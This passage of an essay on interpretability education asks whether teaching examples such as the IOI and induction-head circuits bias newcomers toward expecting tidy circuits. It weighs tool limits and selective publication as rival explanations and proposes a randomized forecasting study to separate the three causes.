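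The people who worked on the early circuits also disagree about how far the lessons apply. Conmy, who co-wrote the IOI paper, has argued that its explanation generalises fairly well, citing as an example the sentences meant to fool the model. These sentences did cause more errors, as the explanation predicts, but the model still preferred the right name in most of them, which the three-step rule doesn't explain. The experiment can therefore teach students to trust or distrust a simple rule, depending on which result the teacher emphasises.

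Beginners were also advised to start with easy problems and then move on, and the field moved on quickly. In January 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* described sparse autoencoders and related methods as the most popular way to split a model into parts without labelled examples. It also warned that attention heads, neurons and layers aren't natural units, and that a single head can have several roles. Its 29 authors include Nanda, Conmy and Heimersheim, who had all worked on the early circuits. That work evidently didn't stop experienced researchers from changing their minds, but beginners may not change theirs as easily.

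Applied work has grown as well. Marks, an interpretability researcher, welcomed the field's greater focus on practical uses but was disappointed that researchers often chose ones where interpretability had little chance of helping. ARENA's 2026 additions have also given newcomers other examples to start from.

A small example can also be useful outside teaching. Potts credits the discovery of induction heads with leading to better state space models, an alternative to transformers. If that is right, expecting to find simple, reusable mechanisms has sometimes led to useful results.

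Despite the turn away from attention heads, researchers who use sparse autoencoders still look for a few nameable parts, which are now features instead of heads. The method builds in this expectation by rewarding the autoencoder for keeping few features active at once. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* questions whether fewer active features make an explanation easier to understand, and notes that sparse autoencoders describe a model's activations better than the mechanisms that produce them.

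Researchers also hoped to find nameable parts before either circuit was described. They had long tried to work out what single neurons in image models detect, and found that many respond to several unrelated things. IOI and induction heads may have strengthened an expectation that newcomers would have picked up anyway.

### Three causes that would look alike

If a survey found that most published circuits consist of a few attention heads following a simple rule, the hypothesis that teaching examples shape what new researchers expect would explain the result, but so would two other hypotheses.

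The tools could lead even someone who had never heard of IOI to results that look like it. Activation patching needs an altered prompt and a clear measure of success, so it is easiest to use on templated sentences with one-token answers. A search that stops once it has recovered most of the behaviour will also return a small circuit, even if the rest of the behaviour is spread across the model. Finding a small part that does the task doesn't prove that the full model relies on it. Machine learning researchers have got networks with random weights to do useful tasks just by deleting some of the weights.

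Selective publication could also be responsible. Suppose researchers start 100 projects, 40 on behaviours with tidy circuits and 60 on behaviours without them. If half of the projects on tidy circuits produce a paper but only a tenth of the others do, the literature will contain 20 tidy circuits and six messy ones. About 77% of published circuits will be tidy, although only 40% of the projects studied behaviours with tidy circuits. The literature would overrepresent tidy circuits even if the researchers' expectations were accurate.

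The three causes also reinforce one another. Tools that work on IOI make similar results easier to publish, which gives teachers more examples of the same kind. Comparing published papers therefore can't show how much of the effect comes from teaching. Comparing graduates of different courses wouldn't show this either, because people who choose a course on circuits may already expect to find neat circuits.

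The examples plausibly have some effect on beginners. The best evidence is the reports about induction heads, since they describe what people believed. There is much less reason to think that the effect is large or lasting. It is probably greatest in people who do the required exercises and then start their own project without reading later work.

### A study that could separate them

An experiment could measure expectations before tools or publication have a chance to affect them. The participants would be people who have built a transformer but haven't yet studied any circuits. The organisers would randomly assign them to one of these groups, with the same teachers and the same number of hours:

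- induction heads followed by IOI
- greater-than, with its MLP layers and many right answers
- a circuit for gender bias, which overlaps with what the model knows about gender
- more practice with building and training transformers, but no circuits

After the lessons, everyone would read short descriptions of behaviours they hadn't studied, with sample prompts and the model's success rate. Before running any experiments, they would estimate the probability of statements such as these:

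1. Attention heads alone can reproduce 80% of the model's performance.
2. Fewer than 5% of the model's connections are enough for the same result.
3. The same components still work after someone rewords the prompts.
4. A rule that fits in two sentences predicts most of the model's mistakes.

The organisers would then compare these estimates with the right answers. One standard measure is the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the estimate and the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false). If someone gives the first statement a probability of 80% and it turns out to be false, the penalty is 0.8² = 0.64. An estimate of 50% would get 0.25. The organisers would also compare the average estimate with how often the statement is true. If the statement about attention heads is true for half of the circuits but the IOI group gives it an average probability of 70%, the group overestimates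 how often it is true by 20 percentage points.

The correct answer for each test circuit should be reliably known. Some circuits could come from models that researchers have trained to contain a known circuit, as in InterpBench, or from small models trained on one task, such as the two-layer IOI model in which the route through the keys matters least. The rest should come from ordinary language models, and at least two teams should map each of these circuits independently, using a measure they agreed on in advance. The results should not be public before the test, since participants or their AI assistants might look them up.

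About half of the test circuits should be tidy. If all of them were messy, a group that had learned to always expect a mess would score well without understanding the circuits. The aim is to find which first circuit leads to accurate estimates, and that may not be the one that makes people most sceptical.

If the groups gave different estimates, teaching would be the likely cause, because nobody would yet have investigated the test circuits or decided what to publish. If all four groups, including the one that had studied no circuits, overestimated attention heads equally, the first example would probably not be the cause.

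A second stage could test the effect of the tools. Everyone would investigate the same behaviour, but a random half would have software that can patch only attention heads, while the other half could also patch MLP layers and single features. If people's conclusions depended on the software and hardly at all on the first circuit they studied, the limits of the tools would matter more than teaching.

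To measure selection, the organisers would record every project that participants began over the following year, including abandoned ones. They could then compare the circuits in published and unpublished projects. They should also repeat the forecasts after six months, because an expectation that disappears after one more exercise wouldn't be much of a problem.

The first stage would need more people than a single bootcamp usually has. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two groups, with the usual 5% threshold and an 80% chance of success, takes about

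2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.5² ≈ 63 people per group

Four groups would need about 250 people, and more if the organisers wanted to compare every pair of groups strictly. ARENA's in-person rounds have had at most 33 participants since 2024, so the organisers would have to recruit people who use the free exercises online.

A bootcamp could run a smaller version and still teach every participant both exercises. Half would do IOI first and the other half modular addition, and everyone would make forecasts before switching. With about 30 people per round, filling two groups of 63 would take four or five rounds.
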